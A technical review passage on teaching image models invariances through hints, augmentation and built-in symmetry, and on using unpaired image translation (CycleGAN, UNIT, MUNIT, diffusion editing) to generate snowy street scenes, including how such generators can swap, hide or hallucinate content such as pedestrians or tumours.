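Researchers have been teaching networks known properties since the early 1990s. Abu-Mostafa (1992), in *A Method for Learning from Hints*, defined a hint as a property that the target function is known to have, or equivalently as a set of functions that includes the target, which is close to a partial specification. For an invariance hint, the training program picks two inputs x and x' that should get the same output and adds the penalty (h(x) − h(x'))². The method treats ordinary labelled examples as another hint.

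Hints can also express rules that give no label. A monotonicity hint requires h(x) ≤ h(x'), and its penalty is (h(x) − h(x'))² if the order is wrong and zero otherwise. Such a hint would suit the traffic relations of Liang and colleagues, which imply that a car should slow down but don't specify a speed. A program that trains on several hints has to divide training time among them. One of Abu-Mostafa's schedules always picks the hint that the model currently violates most.

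Another line of work turned prior knowledge into extra training data, which Niyogi, Girosi and Poggio (1998) called virtual examples. In *Incorporating Prior Information in Machine Learning by Creating Virtual Examples*, they showed that adding such data is, in some settings, mathematically equivalent to adding a penalty to the loss.

Training on virtual examples was slow on the computers of the time, and *Tangent Prop*, by Simard, Victorri and colleagues, proposed a way to do without them. They pointed out that a slightly rotated digit takes as long to process as a new picture but teaches the network very little, because it is so similar to the original. Their method instead penalises the rate at which the output changes as the picture begins to rotate. To find the direction in which the picture changes, a program rotates it by a tiny angle, subtracts the original pixel by pixel and divides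 by the angle. The result is called a tangent vector, and the penalty is the squared rate of change of the output along it.

In a test with a small network that had to learn a curve with three flat stretches, this method settled after about 1,300 passes through the data, compared with 8,000 for training on distorted copies. Each pass also took less computation, so the method was about ten times faster overall. Leen later showed that for small changes the two methods optimize nearly the same objective, with the spread of the distortions corresponding to the weight of the penalty. But tangent vectors describe only what happens near the original picture, and ten centimetres of snow on a street is too large a change for that.

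In *Generative Hints*, Dimnaku, Abu-Mostafa and Kavranoglu (2025) trained a GAN on each of several picture collections and used it to make new, unlabelled pictures. They shifted, rotated, recoloured or cropped these pictures and penalised the classifier for any change in its output. The baseline classifiers were trained on labelled pictures altered in the same ways, so the comparison was fair in that respect.

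The baselines had not fully learned the invariances. On the generated pictures, a baseline's outputs before and after a change differed by an average of 0.18 to 0.77, depending on the collection and the network. The measure is a symmetric form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The extra penalty cut this difference by a factor of at least 200, and in some cases by more than a million. Accuracy rose much less, by 0.07 to 1.3 percentage points on four collections of cars, aircraft, birds and flowers, averaged over the types of change. Most of the baselines' mistakes evidently had other causes, such as the similarity between two models of aircraft.

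### Averaging over a group

Transformed copies can help even when there is no misleading cue to remove. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* explains this as a reduction in noise. Start with a picture x and apply every change in a group, for example every rotation. The resulting set of pictures is called the orbit of x. For any quantity f that depends on the picture, such as the loss, let f̄(x) be its average over the orbit. If transformed pictures are exactly as common as the originals, then:

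Var f(X) = Var f̄(X) + E[Var_g f(gX)]

The last term is the variation within orbits, which is unrelated to the label. Averaging over each orbit removes this variation without changing the mean. Training then depends less on which version of each scene the photographer captured.

One of the paper's experiments estimates a row of 100 numbers from one noisy measurement of each, when the true row reads the same forwards and backwards. Averaging each measurement with its mirror image halves the mean squared error, because the two measure the same number with independent noise. The gain is larger when the transformed copies differ more in what they would teach the model. This agrees with Simard and colleagues' complaint about slightly rotated digits and suggests that ten nearly identical snowfalls would help little more than one.

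Few real changes satisfy the theory's condition exactly. Mirroring a street scene from Germany, for example, puts the traffic on the left. If half the pictures in a data set are mirrored, the data no longer match real German traffic, and a model may learn something slightly wrong from them. The paper calls this error bias and shows that it grows with the distance between the distributions of the real and transformed data. Augmentation therefore helps only if it removes more noise than it adds bias. Mirroring is probably harmless for a pedestrian detector, but it would be a poor idea for a program that decides which lane to drive in.

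The theory also covers a stricter method, which restricts training to models that obey the invariance exactly. In some simple cases, including the row of numbers, this gives the same result as augmentation. In general, augmentation cannot always match it, because augmentation only penalises models that break the rule and does not exclude them. The stricter method can be hard to compute, because for a large network nobody may know how to describe the set of models that obey a given combination of rotations, shifts and colour changes.

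### Learned and built-in invariance

Abu-Mostafa offered hints for cases where engineers cannot build the property into the model, and wrote that building it in gives the full benefit whenever feasible. Recent experiments mostly support this. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) measured how far networks were from treating rotated inputs correctly. In a simple model that took six numbers as input, training on rotated examples left an error of about 0.05. In a larger model that first encoded its input, the error was 4.4 without rotated examples and 11.4 with them, so augmentation did not help. A version with the symmetry built in had an error of about 0.000008, which is rounding error.

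Unlike a built-in invariance, a learned one is also limited by the range of the training data. If all the original pictures show daytime streets, the snowy copies do too, and the model gets no examples of snow at night.

One way to narrow the gap is to average the model's outputs over all transformed versions of the input each time the model runs. For mirroring, a program would run the detector on the picture and its mirror image and average the two results. Mirroring the input only swaps the two results, so their average can't change. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) found that a small network trained on transformed examples missed a target that the built-in version reached, and that this kind of averaging closed the gap completely. This averaging can't be done for snow, because a car in a snowstorm has no clear version of the scene to average with.

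Another way is to change the training. *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025) shows that combining augmentation with a suitable penalty makes the set of networks that obey the symmetry an attractor, so a network close to obeying it moves closer as training continues. This does not guarantee that every network will come to obey the symmetry from any starting point.

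More computing power can also make up for some of the difference. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches using transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict how rigid objects move and collide. Networks with built-in symmetry needed less data, but networks without it could close that gap with augmentation if they trained for enough passes through the data. The networks with built-in symmetry still performed better at every fixed amount of computing tested.

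However, *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) notes that real data often break a symmetry slightly, for instance through biased measurements, and that a model forced to obey the symmetry exactly can then perform worse. A pedestrian detector that treated all rotations alike could not use the fact that pedestrians are usually upright and the sky is usually above them. Augmentation lets engineers choose how large the changes are, for example by rotating pictures by no more than five degrees.

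A learned invariance is approximate, so it has to be measured. The obvious score is the share of test pictures for which the model's answer stays the same under every change tried. Liao, Zhang and Chen (2021), in *ML4ML*, showed that this score misses much of how a model responds to a change. They compared twelve image classifiers with almost the same score for rotations of up to 15 degrees. As the angle changed, some classifiers' confidence and internal signals shifted smoothly, while others' jumped abruptly at particular angles. Liao and colleagues classed five of the twelve as invariant to rotation and seven as not.

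### Invariances that are too broad

Every change so far has preserved the correct label, but some changes don't. In the standard example, turning a handwritten 6 upside down makes it a 9. A model that ignores all rotations gives the same answer for both digits, so it gets one of them wrong. Under the average loss, it receives nearly identical pictures with contradictory labels, and if 6s and 9s are equally common, its best prediction is a probability of one half for each.

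Even small rotations cause the same problem as the one-pixel shift when they are repeated. This can happen if engineers also apply a consistency loss to pictures they have already rotated. Twelve turns of 15 degrees add up to 180 degrees, so a model that gives the same output after every turn will again confuse 6 with 9.

Jacobsen and colleagues call the general problem excessive invariance, meaning that a model's output stays the same when a change alters the correct label. To look for such changes, they built a classifier that can run backwards. It turns a picture into a list of numbers, uses a few of them to choose the label and ignores the rest. They combined the few deciding numbers from one picture with the remaining numbers from a second, then ran the classifier backwards to produce the corresponding picture. The results looked like the second picture, but the classifier gave them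 exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 labels as the first. A search also found such pictures for an ordinary network.

These networks ignored the object even though nobody had specified that they should. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this to the usual loss, which rewards a model for using enough information to predict the label but not for using the rest. In their digit experiments, adding a penalty for label information in the ignored numbers reduced the errors, but many remained. With shuffled textures, the reversible network's error rate fell from 74% to 60%.

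Engineers can also cause excessive invariance by training for it. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied models designed to ignore small changes to pixels. Many researchers had treated this as a safe rule for MNIST: if no pixel changes by more than a limit ε, the digit stays the same. One published model came with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of the test digits, no change within ε = 0.4 could alter its correct answer. (Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1.)

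Tramèr and colleagues then edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, trying to turn each into a different digit, and showed them to human evaluators along with unaltered ones. For 88% of the edited digits, at least 70% of the evaluators agreed on a new label. The model agreed with the evaluators on only 12%, about the rate expected from guessing. The proof was correct, but the rule it concerned was false for these pictures.

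Models that ignored more did worse on digits that had been automatically altered so that people read them as a different digit. An ordinary network agreed with people 51% of the time, while five networks designed to resist pixel changes agreed 8% to 27% of the time. Some of the five were built for smaller or different kinds of change, so this is not a fair test of each design. But Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks with increasing values of ε, and agreement fell as ε rose.

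The ordinary MNIST test had not revealed the problem because its digits are centred, upright and clean. In images this uniform, crude features can predict the label and persist through large changes to the pixels. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, but it would be of little use for recognising handwritten digits in general.

A better limit than ε would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as solving the original task. Suppose we had a measure of distance by which every picture with the same correct label as x was closer to x than any picture with a different label. A program could then classify any new picture without error by finding the nearest labelled example. Limits on snow are similarly hard to set. A depth of snow that hides a child at the far end of the street leaves an adult at the kerb visible,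 so any single limit will be too strict for some pictures or too loose for others. Setting the right limit for each picture would require a program that could always tell whether the person was still visible, and such a program would already be an excellent pedestrian detector.

Augmentation can reduce the damage if it varies something that does not matter. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks to withstand small rotations and shifts as well as changes in pixel brightness. This made it harder for the networks to rely on crude features, and their classifications matched people's more often than those of networks trained on brightness changes alone. Networks trained with large values of ε still matched people's classifications less often than a network with no such training.

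## Learning a transformation from unpaired images, and what it can change by mistake

All of these training methods need a function that adds snow. A network could learn one most easily from matched pairs, meaning photographs of the same street from the same spot, with and without snow. Training would then be ordinary supervised learning, with the clear picture as the input and the snowy one as the correct output. But such pairs are rare, because other things change between the two photographs. A photographer who returns to a crossing after a snowfall will find different cars, different people and the sun at a different angle. A network trained on those two pictures would learn to make these changes as well as add snow. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) point out in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* that for some translations nobody can even define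 the right output, since no particular zebra is the correct counterpart of a given horse.

Two separate collections of images are much easier to get than matched pairs. To change the season in landscape photographs, Zhu and colleagues downloaded 854 winter and 1,273 summer pictures of Yosemite from Flickr, without matching any of them. Learning to convert pictures from one condition to another this way is called unpaired image-to-image translation, and their method, CycleGAN, is the best-known example.

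### How CycleGAN works

CycleGAN trains four networks together. Generator G turns clear pictures (X) into snowy ones (Y), and generator F does the reverse. Discriminator D_Y estimates the probability that a snowy picture is real, and D_X does the same for clear pictures.

The adversarial loss for G and D_Y is:

L_GAN(G, D_Y) = E_y[log D_Y(y)] + E_x[log(1 − D_Y(G(x)))]

Here E_y is the average over real snowy pictures and E_x is the average over clear ones. Training adjusts D_Y to raise the loss and G to lower it. If D_Y gives real snowy pictures a 0.9 probability of being real and generated ones 0.2, the loss is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33. If G improves until D_Y can no longer distinguish generated pictures from real ones and outputs 0.5 for every picture, the loss falls to about −1.39. A second loss of the same form trains F and D_X.

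The adversarial loss depends only on whether the outputs look like snowy pictures. G could turn an empty motorway into a snowy schoolyard without penalty, as long as the outputs as a whole resembled the snowy collection. In practice, training with this loss alone often leads to mode collapse, in which G produces the same output for every input.

Zhu and colleagues therefore also required translations to be reversible, just as a sentence translated from English to French and back should come out unchanged. The cycle loss measures how far a picture is from the original after a round trip:

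L_cyc(G, F) = E_x[‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁] + E_y[‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁]

The notation ‖·‖₁ means the sum of the absolute differences over all pixels. If G replaces the motorway with a schoolyard, F has to reconstruct the motorway from a picture of a schoolyard, which looks impossible. The full objective is:

L = L_GAN(G, D_Y) + L_GAN(F, D_X) + λL_cyc

Zhu and colleagues set λ to 10. At each training step, the program takes one picture from each collection, translates both, translates them back and adjusts the four networks. After 200 passes through the data, an engineer who only wants to add snow can keep G and discard the other three networks.

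Zhu and colleagues tested CycleGAN on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs with maps that label every pixel as road, car, building and so on. They trained it to turn photographs into maps without telling it which map belonged to which photograph. It labelled 58% of pixels correctly, compared with 85% for pix2pix, a similar method trained on the matched pairs. When trained with the adversarial losses alone, the network produced the same map for every photograph but still labelled 53% of pixels correctly, evidently because street photographs are so alike that one fixed map gets most of the road right. When every class of object counted equally, regardless of how many pixels it covered, the accuracies were 11% for the fixed map, 22% for CycleGAN and 40% for pix2pix.

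### Shared codes and varied snowfalls

*Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation Networks* (Liu, Breuel and Kautz, 2017) introduced UNIT, a method that assumes a picture and its translation correspond to the same list of numbers z, called a latent code. For a clear picture and its snowy counterpart, this code describes the scene at a high level, for instance "car in front, trees in back".

UNIT has an encoder and a generator for each condition. Encoder E₁ turns a clear picture into a code, and generator G₁ turns a code into a clear picture. E₂ and G₂ do the same for snowy pictures. To add snow to a clear picture x, the program computes G₂(E₁(x)). The training loss penalises errors in rebuilding each picture, both directly from its own code and after translating it to the other condition and back. The loss also includes adversarial losses like CycleGAN's and a term that keeps the codes close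 to a standard normal distribution.

Liu and colleagues make the two encoders share their last layers and the two generators share their first layers to encourage a common code. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee a common meaning. The same number might stand for a car in clear pictures and a bus in snowy ones, so they rely on the adversarial training to make the meanings match. If two pictures share a code, a round trip must return the original, so UNIT's assumption implies CycleGAN's, but not the reverse.

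CycleGAN gives only one snowy version of each picture, although the same street could have a light dusting at dawn or deep slush at dusk. *Multimodal Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) addressed this with MUNIT, which splits the code into a content code c and a style code s. The content code describes the spatial structure of the scene and has the same meaning in both conditions. The style code describes how the scene is rendered, and each condition has its own set of styles. To add snow, the program extracts c from the clear picture, draws a random snowy style s₂ and computes G₂(c, s₂). Repeating this with new draws of s₂ gives different snowy versions of the same street.

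The training loss requires the encoders to recover both codes from the output:

‖E₂ᶜ(G₂(c, s₂)) − c‖₁ and ‖E₂ˢ(G₂(c, s₂)) − s₂‖₁

The content term penalises a generator that loses part of the scene, and the style term penalises one that does not use the randomly drawn style code. Huang and colleagues prove that CycleGAN's strict cycle loss would force a single output for each input. They use a weaker condition, which requires the program to recover the original picture only when it translates back with that picture's original style code.

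MUNIT learns from the images how to separate content from style, and its loss has no term for pedestrians. The method also assumes that both collections have the same distribution of content. If people stay indoors when it snows, the snowy collection will contain fewer pedestrians, and the network can match that collection better by treating people as part of the clear-weather style.

### What the two collections leave open

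A perfect score on all of these losses does not guarantee the right translation. Suppose half of the clear pictures and half of the snowy pictures show an empty Elm Street, and the rest show the street with a woman on the crossing. A correct generator G adds snow and changes nothing else. A swapped generator G′ adds snow but also removes the woman from every picture that shows her and inserts her into every picture that doesn't. Its partner F′ removes the snow and reverses the swap.

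| Clear picture x | Correct G(x) | Swapped G′(x) | Round trip F′(G′(x)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty street | Snow, empty street | Snow, woman | Empty street |
| Street with woman | Snow, woman | Snow, empty street | Street with woman |

Half of each generator's outputs show the woman, as do half of the real snowy pictures, so no discriminator can distinguish the outputs from real pictures. Each round trip returns the original, so the cycle loss is zero. But the swapped generator lacks label preservation, the property that the original's label is still correct for the transformed example. If engineers keep the old labels, every snowy picture it makes is mislabeled.

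In general, let m be a rearrangement of the clear pictures that does not change how common each kind of picture is, such as the swap on Elm Street. Suppose G and F are perfect, and define G′(x) = G(m(x)) and F′(y) = m⁻¹(F(y)). Since m(x) has the same distribution as x, G′ produces the same distribution of snowy pictures as G. The round trip also returns the original picture, since F′(G′(x)) = m⁻¹(F(G(m(x)))) = m⁻¹(m(x)) = x.

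*Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space* (Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen, 2020) proves this and the converse, that any two perfect solutions differ by exactly one such rearrangement. If the pictures vary continuously in any respect, such as lighting or the size of objects, there are infinitely many rearrangements. Rearrangements are also possible when the groups are unequal. If 30% of the clear pictures show someone, m can exchange a third of those pictures for an equal number of empty streets. Liu and colleagues express the same problem in terms of probability: the two collections determine how common each clear and each snowy picture is, but not which clear picture belongs with which snowy one, unless one adds an assumption.

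Networks do sometimes learn a swap. Moriakov and colleagues trained a CycleGAN to translate MNIST's handwritten digits into digits from the same collection. The natural solution was to leave every digit unchanged, but the network tended to permute them, for instance turning 2s into 6s and 6s into 2s. Zhu and colleagues found that CycleGAN sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings in street photographs. It also often turned daytime paintings into photographs of sunsets. To discourage such colour changes, they added an identity loss, which penalises G for altering a picture that already belongs to the target collection.

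Both losses would allow a network that translates handbags into shoes to also turn stripes into checks and checks into stripes. Galanti, Wolf and Benaim (2017), in *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings*, ask why this doesn't happen. They hypothesize that the intended translation is usually the simplest one, and that a small enough network cannot represent the others.

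They illustrate this with points on a line. The points (x₁, 0.5), with x₁ spread evenly between 0 and 1, should move to (x₁, 2). Infinitely many maps produce the right distribution, but a network with a single hidden layer of two units can represent only two of them. One is the intended map, and the other sends each point to (1 − x₁, 2), which reverses left and right. Simplicity therefore excludes every wrong map except the mirror image. Simplicity would help more in the Elm Street example, because repainting a woman is much harder than leaving her where she is. Galanti and colleagues also predict that engineers must choose the size of the network carefully, because a larger network can represent more unwanted maps.

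A CycleGAN's training loss can also be only slightly higher for a mirrored brain scan than for a usable one. Moriakov and colleagues trained CycleGANs to translate between two types of MRI scan, T1 and Flair, and then flipped the outputs, exchanging the left and right sides of the brain. In a model without an identity term, the flip raised the loss only from 0.83 to 1.01. But the flipped Flair scans were much less like the real ones, with a standard measure of similarity falling from 23.8 to 15.4 decibels.

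Moriakov and colleagues then added a penalty that, as written, grows with any change a generator makes to its input. At a weight of 10, flipping the outputs raised the loss from 0.46 to 2.31, so the penalty strongly discouraged flipping. But the unflipped translations improved only to 24.6 decibels, and a weight of 20 gave 24.0. Such a penalty would also discourage adding snow, which is supposed to change many pixels.

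### Extra information that removes the ambiguity

A translation is identifiable if the data and assumptions leave only one solution. In *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability*, Shrestha and Fu (2025) restate their earlier theorem that translating class by class can achieve this. The same generator must turn clear pictures with a pedestrian into the distribution of snowy pictures with a pedestrian, and clear empty streets into the distribution of snowy empty streets. The swapped generator on Elm Street fails both conditions.

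The theorem requires classes that differ enough to rule out every other swap too. For any two separate regions A and B of the space of clear pictures, there must be a class u for which P(A | u) ≠ P(B | u). If pictures of a woman on the left of the crossing are as common as pictures of her on the right in every class, a generator could exchange the two without detection. Engineers who use position labels would then have to add "left" and "right" as classes. The method also requires a class label for every picture in both collections.

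In *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026) replace all these labels with one matched pair and an assumption about the translation. They assume that each input pixel influences few output pixels, and that for every input pixel there is a group of output pixels whose only common influence is that pixel. Their method considers the reversible maps that produce the right distribution and translate the matched pair correctly, and chooses the one with the fewest influences of input pixels on output pixels.

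The proof has three steps. Choosing the maps with the fewest influences leaves only those that differ from the correct one by reordering the input pixels and transforming each separately. Only finitely many of these also match the distributions. A matched pair picked at random then rules out all the remaining wrong ones with probability one.

Shrestha and colleagues tested this by translating MNIST digits into digits rotated by 90 degrees, and outline drawings of shoes into photographs of shoes rotated by 90 degrees. The digit scores measure pixel differences, and the shoe scores use a trained network to measure differences in appearance. Lower scores are better in both columns.

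| Method | Extra information | Digits | Shoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | none | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| UNIT | none | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| MUNIT | none | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Class-by-class matching | a label for every picture | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Few influences plus matched pairs | 1 pair for digits, 10 for shoes | 0.20 | 0.32 |

One pair was enough to beat full labels on the digits, but it took ten pairs to come close on the shoes. Shrestha and colleagues attribute this gap between theory and practice to imperfect training and to real images that only roughly satisfy the theory's assumptions. They rotated the shoes to make mismatches easier to see, so the poor scores of CycleGAN, UNIT and MUNIT don't indicate how often these methods would fail on street images, where everything stays in place.

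Snow fits the theory badly in other ways. The theorem assumes one correct output for each picture and a reversible map, but the same street can have many possible snowfalls, and each hides parts of the street that the reverse map would have to recover. Whether a pixel should turn white also depends on whether it belongs to a pavement or a face, which a network can only determine from many surrounding pixels. Even one exact pair of pictures, with and without snow, requires the street to stay the same until it snows.

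### Information hidden in faint signals

Another weakness of the cycle loss is that a generator can satisfy it without preserving anything a person would see. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. When the model translated photographs into maps and back, the reconstructed photographs were nearly identical to the originals, even though a map leaves out most of a photograph's detail, such as the colour of roofs and the positions of trees. In one case, the reconstruction exactly reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the roof was plain grey on the generated map.

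Chu and colleagues amplified the contrast of the generated maps and found fine patterns in areas that had looked uniform. Real maps lacked these patterns. To test whether the patterns carried the missing details, they added random noise to the generated maps and measured how much the reconstructed photographs changed, averaging over 50 photographs. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 brightness levels out of 256, which is too faint to see, caused almost the largest change they measured. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise had little effect. The photograph's details were therefore mostly in a faint, fine-grained signal, not in the visible map.

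They also chose a photograph and searched for small changes to unrelated maps that would make the second generator produce it. For virtually any map, a change too faint to notice was enough. The required changes became smaller as CycleGAN trained, which suggests that both generators had adapted to using such signals.

Translating clear weather to snow has the same imbalance, because snow covers lane markings and kerbs that F must restore. If G paints over a child at the far end of the street, it can leave a trace from which F reconstructs the child, and the cycle loss stays low. This is why G can turn the motorway into a schoolyard despite the cycle loss. A low cycle loss is therefore weak evidence that a generator has preserved a label.

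A detector trained on the generated pictures could also learn the traces as spurious cues. Saving the pictures as JPEGs or adding a little noise before training is an easy precaution. Chu and colleagues showed that this broke the reconstruction, but they did not show that it removed every trace a detector could learn. They suggest giving the generator an extra channel to store information that the visible picture cannot contain. MUNIT's style codes partly serve this purpose, since the program keeps the original style and uses it when translating the picture back.

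### Tumours that appear and disappear

On Elm Street, the losses allowed a swap because the woman was equally common in both collections. If the proportions differ, a generator that matches the target collection perfectly must change some labels. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) demonstrated this in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, using simulated brain scans from a public collection.

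They translated Flair scans into T1 scans, using 1,700 image slices, half of which showed a tumour. They set aside 300 slices for testing and built training sets from the other 1,400. For CycleGAN, half the slices in the Flair collection always showed tumours, while the share in the T1 collection varied from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They also trained two methods on matched pairs, with the same share of tumours on both sides. One was a conditional GAN, whose discriminator receives the original along with the translation. The other, L1, had no discriminator and minimised the difference between each translated pixel and the correct one. They trained each of the three methods at 11 proportions, which gave 33 models.

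A separate classifier then labelled each translated test slice as showing a tumour or not. As tumours became more common in the T1 collection, more of CycleGAN's translations were labelled as showing one. CycleGAN removed tumours from sick patients' scans when that collection contained none, and added them to healthy patients' scans when it contained only tumours. The labels were more stable for the conditional GAN's translations, but the pixel errors in those translations still depended on the share of tumours. L1 was the most consistent, and failed mainly when it was trained without tumours and then had to translate scans that contained them.

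The classifier was only 80% accurate, so its label for any single slice is unreliable. But Cohen and colleagues used it on the same 300 test slices for every model, and its mistakes would not naturally produce a trend that follows the share of tumour images in the T1 collection. They could also compare each translation with the true T1 scan, and their examples show tumours growing gradually as that share increases. They acknowledge that the extreme proportions are exaggerated, and ordinary collections would usually produce smaller distortions.

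The size of the distortion follows from simple accounting. Let p be the share of tumours in the source collection and q the share in the target collection. If the generator erases a share e of the tumours and adds tumours to a share a of the healthy scans, then matching the target requires:

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)a = q

With p = 50% and q = 40%, a generator that adds no tumours must erase 20% of them. If 1,000 scans show a tumour, 200 of them become healthy-looking images still labelled "diseased". If the training set also contains 1,000 correctly translated healthy scans, one in six of its 1,200 healthy-looking images has the wrong label. A classifier that judges by the visible anatomy will learn to give a healthy brain a one-in-six chance of having a tumour. If the 200 images contain faint traces of their erased tumours, training also rewards the classifier for detecting those traces, which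 real scans don't contain.

Cohen and colleagues advise against showing such translations to doctors for diagnosis, but say they do not want to discourage using them as training data. That use is reasonable when the collections are well matched and the trained model is then tested on real images, since the benefit of more varied data can outweigh the harm from some wrong labels. The direction of the errors also matters. If a generator erases pedestrians from pictures labelled "yes", a detector learns to report people on empty snowy streets, which causes unnecessary braking. It is worse if the generator adds pedestrians to pictures labelled "no", because the detector then learns to ignore people in snow.

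### Finding and preventing changed labels

The first step is to give both collections the same share of pedestrians, which removes the pressure to add or erase them but still permits the Elm Street swap. Class-conditional translation deals with both problems by matching snowy pedestrians with clear pedestrians and snowy empty streets with clear empty streets. However, it needs labels for the snowy pictures, and the engineers may have wanted a generator because they had too few such labels. It also preserves only the labelled classes. A generator that matches "tumour" with "tumour" can still enlarge a small tumour, and one that matches pedestrians can replace a wheelchair user with somebody standing.

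Another approach is to protect parts of the picture. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, suggests an additional loss that penalises a generator for changing areas annotated as tumour. Engineers could do the same for the boxes that mark pedestrians. But snow should change those pixels too, since it falls in front of people and settles on their hats. If the loss keeps snow out of the boxes, a snow-free rectangle becomes a perfect cue for a pedestrian. The loss also doesn't stop the generator from adding a new person outside the boxes.

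Engineers can also filter the results with a classifier. Suppose they filter the 1,000 translated scans, 200 of which have lost their tumour, with a classifier that is 80% accurate on both the good and the bad images. It keeps 640 of the 800 good images and 40 of the 200 bad ones. This reduces the share of wrong labels from 20% to about 6%, but it also discards 160 good images. Those 160 are probably not a random selection, because a classifier will tend to miss small or faint tumours. The filtered set then lacks the difficult cases that the engineers most wanted, and the same problem affects a filter for snowy pedestrians.

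People can check the pictures instead, as they did for the diffusion images in Yang and colleagues' study of misleading objects. They are better at noticing a missing pedestrian, but they are slow, so they can only check a sample of a large set. If they find no changed labels in 200 random pictures, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5% (at 95% confidence), which would be 1,500 wrong labels in a set of 100,000. People would also miss the faint signals that Chu and colleagues found.

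The most direct check is to compare a translated image with a real counterpart, as Cohen and colleagues did with their paired scans. A handful of real pairs would be too few to train on but could still show that a generator erases people. Street pairs would have to come from staged scenes, with someone standing in the same place before and after a snowfall, or from a graphics program that renders each scene with and without snow. Staged scenes cover few situations, and a generator that preserves people in simulated snow may still erase them from real photographs. A pixel difference is also not always an error, because generated snow can differ from the real snow without being wrong.

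### Text-guided editing and video models

By 2026, general diffusion models had largely replaced CycleGAN for changing the weather in pictures. These models are already trained on enormous numbers of captioned pictures, so engineers can describe the weather they want without collecting snowy pictures or training a new generator.

The result of an edit depends on how much random noise ε the program mixes into the photograph x₀ before the network removes it:

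x_t = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε

The number *a* sets how much of the original remains, from 1 (the untouched photograph) to 0 (pure noise). When *a* is close to 1, the output keeps the street but has hardly any snow. Lowering *a* toward 0 allows deep snow, but the network then has to generate much of the street itself.

Noise hides small objects before large ones. Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1, a is 0.1, and a building of 40,000 pixels differs from its surroundings by 0.2. Averaging over that many pixels cancels most of the noise, and the building stands out from the remaining noise by a factor of about 13. A distant child with the same contrast who covers 24 pixels is lost, because the remaining noise is three times as large as the difference. The network must then fill in the spot from what it has learned about snowy streets, where people may be rare. The pictures it originally trained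 on can therefore have the same influence as the T1 collection in Cohen and colleagues' experiment, except that engineers usually don't know what proportions they contain.

Several methods limit unintended changes. A program can restrict the edit to part of the picture, or supply the network with outlines and a depth map that the output must follow. Some editing models train on before-and-after pairs, but many of these pairs come from other generators and may contain their mistakes. Video world models can generate whole drives by continuing a scene from earlier frames, often using the car's planned movements as well. Engineers can specify the position of every pedestrian, which supplies the labels in advance, but they still have to check that the video shows those people and nobody else in every frame.

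Changing the generator does not by itself remove the ambiguity of unpaired training. Shrestha and Fu compared CycleGAN with two versions of flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion that many newer generators use, at turning photographs of faces into cartoons. All three produced cartoons of people other than those in the photographs. An earlier GAN by Shrestha and Fu, which translated class by class, preserved the content better.

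Adding classes to flow matching was harder. In basic flow matching, a program picks a source picture x and a target picture y, draws the straight line (1 − t)x + ty between them, and trains a network to predict the direction of travel at each point. Where lines cross, the network learns the average of their directions. In a toy example with two classes, Shrestha and Fu matched each class with its correct counterpart, but the lines crossed halfway and the network sent points to the wrong class. They solved this by learning separate curved paths for each class.

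The models in these experiments were trained on two unpaired collections of images, and a text-guided editor trained on captions or matched edits may make such mistakes less often. But in driving tests by Liang and colleagues in 2025, which are closer to current practice, one generator removed trees while adding pedestrians, so models newer than CycleGAN can still change things nobody asked them to change. The pass rates in those tests combine all kinds of failure, so they do not show how often an edit removed or added a person.

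## Training classifiers on generated weather and lighting

A generator that sometimes adds or erases a pedestrian can still be worth using if models trained on its pictures do better on pictures it did not produce. Robey, Hassani and Pappas tested this on twelve image collections in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020). They trained a generator on unlabelled pictures from two conditions, such as traffic signs with and without snow, then used it to alter the labelled pictures on which they trained a classifier.

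### Three ways to use a generator

Robey and colleagues write the generator as G(x, δ), where x is a picture and δ is a short list of numbers that selects one version of the change. One value of δ might give a dusting of snow and another a blizzard. They built most of their generators with MUNIT and used its style code as δ. The code had two numbers for small pictures, such as digits, and eight for larger ones.

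Ideally, they would use min-max training, in which the classifier h learns from the δ that maximizes its loss on each picture. They tried three ways to approximate this.

Model-based data augmentation (MDA) does not look for the worst δ at all. It draws k random values for each picture and minimises

Σᵢ ℓ(h(G(x, δᵢ)), y) + λℓ(h(x), y)

The second term keeps the original picture in training. The usual settings were k = 3 and λ = 1, so each original counted as much as one of its three altered copies.

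Model-based robust training (MRT) also draws δ at random, usually ten times, but trains only on the original image and the generated image with the highest loss. Model-based adversarial training (MAT) starts at δ = 0 and usually takes ten small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss fastest. MAT needs a differentiable generator. The other two methods would also work with an ordinary graphics program.

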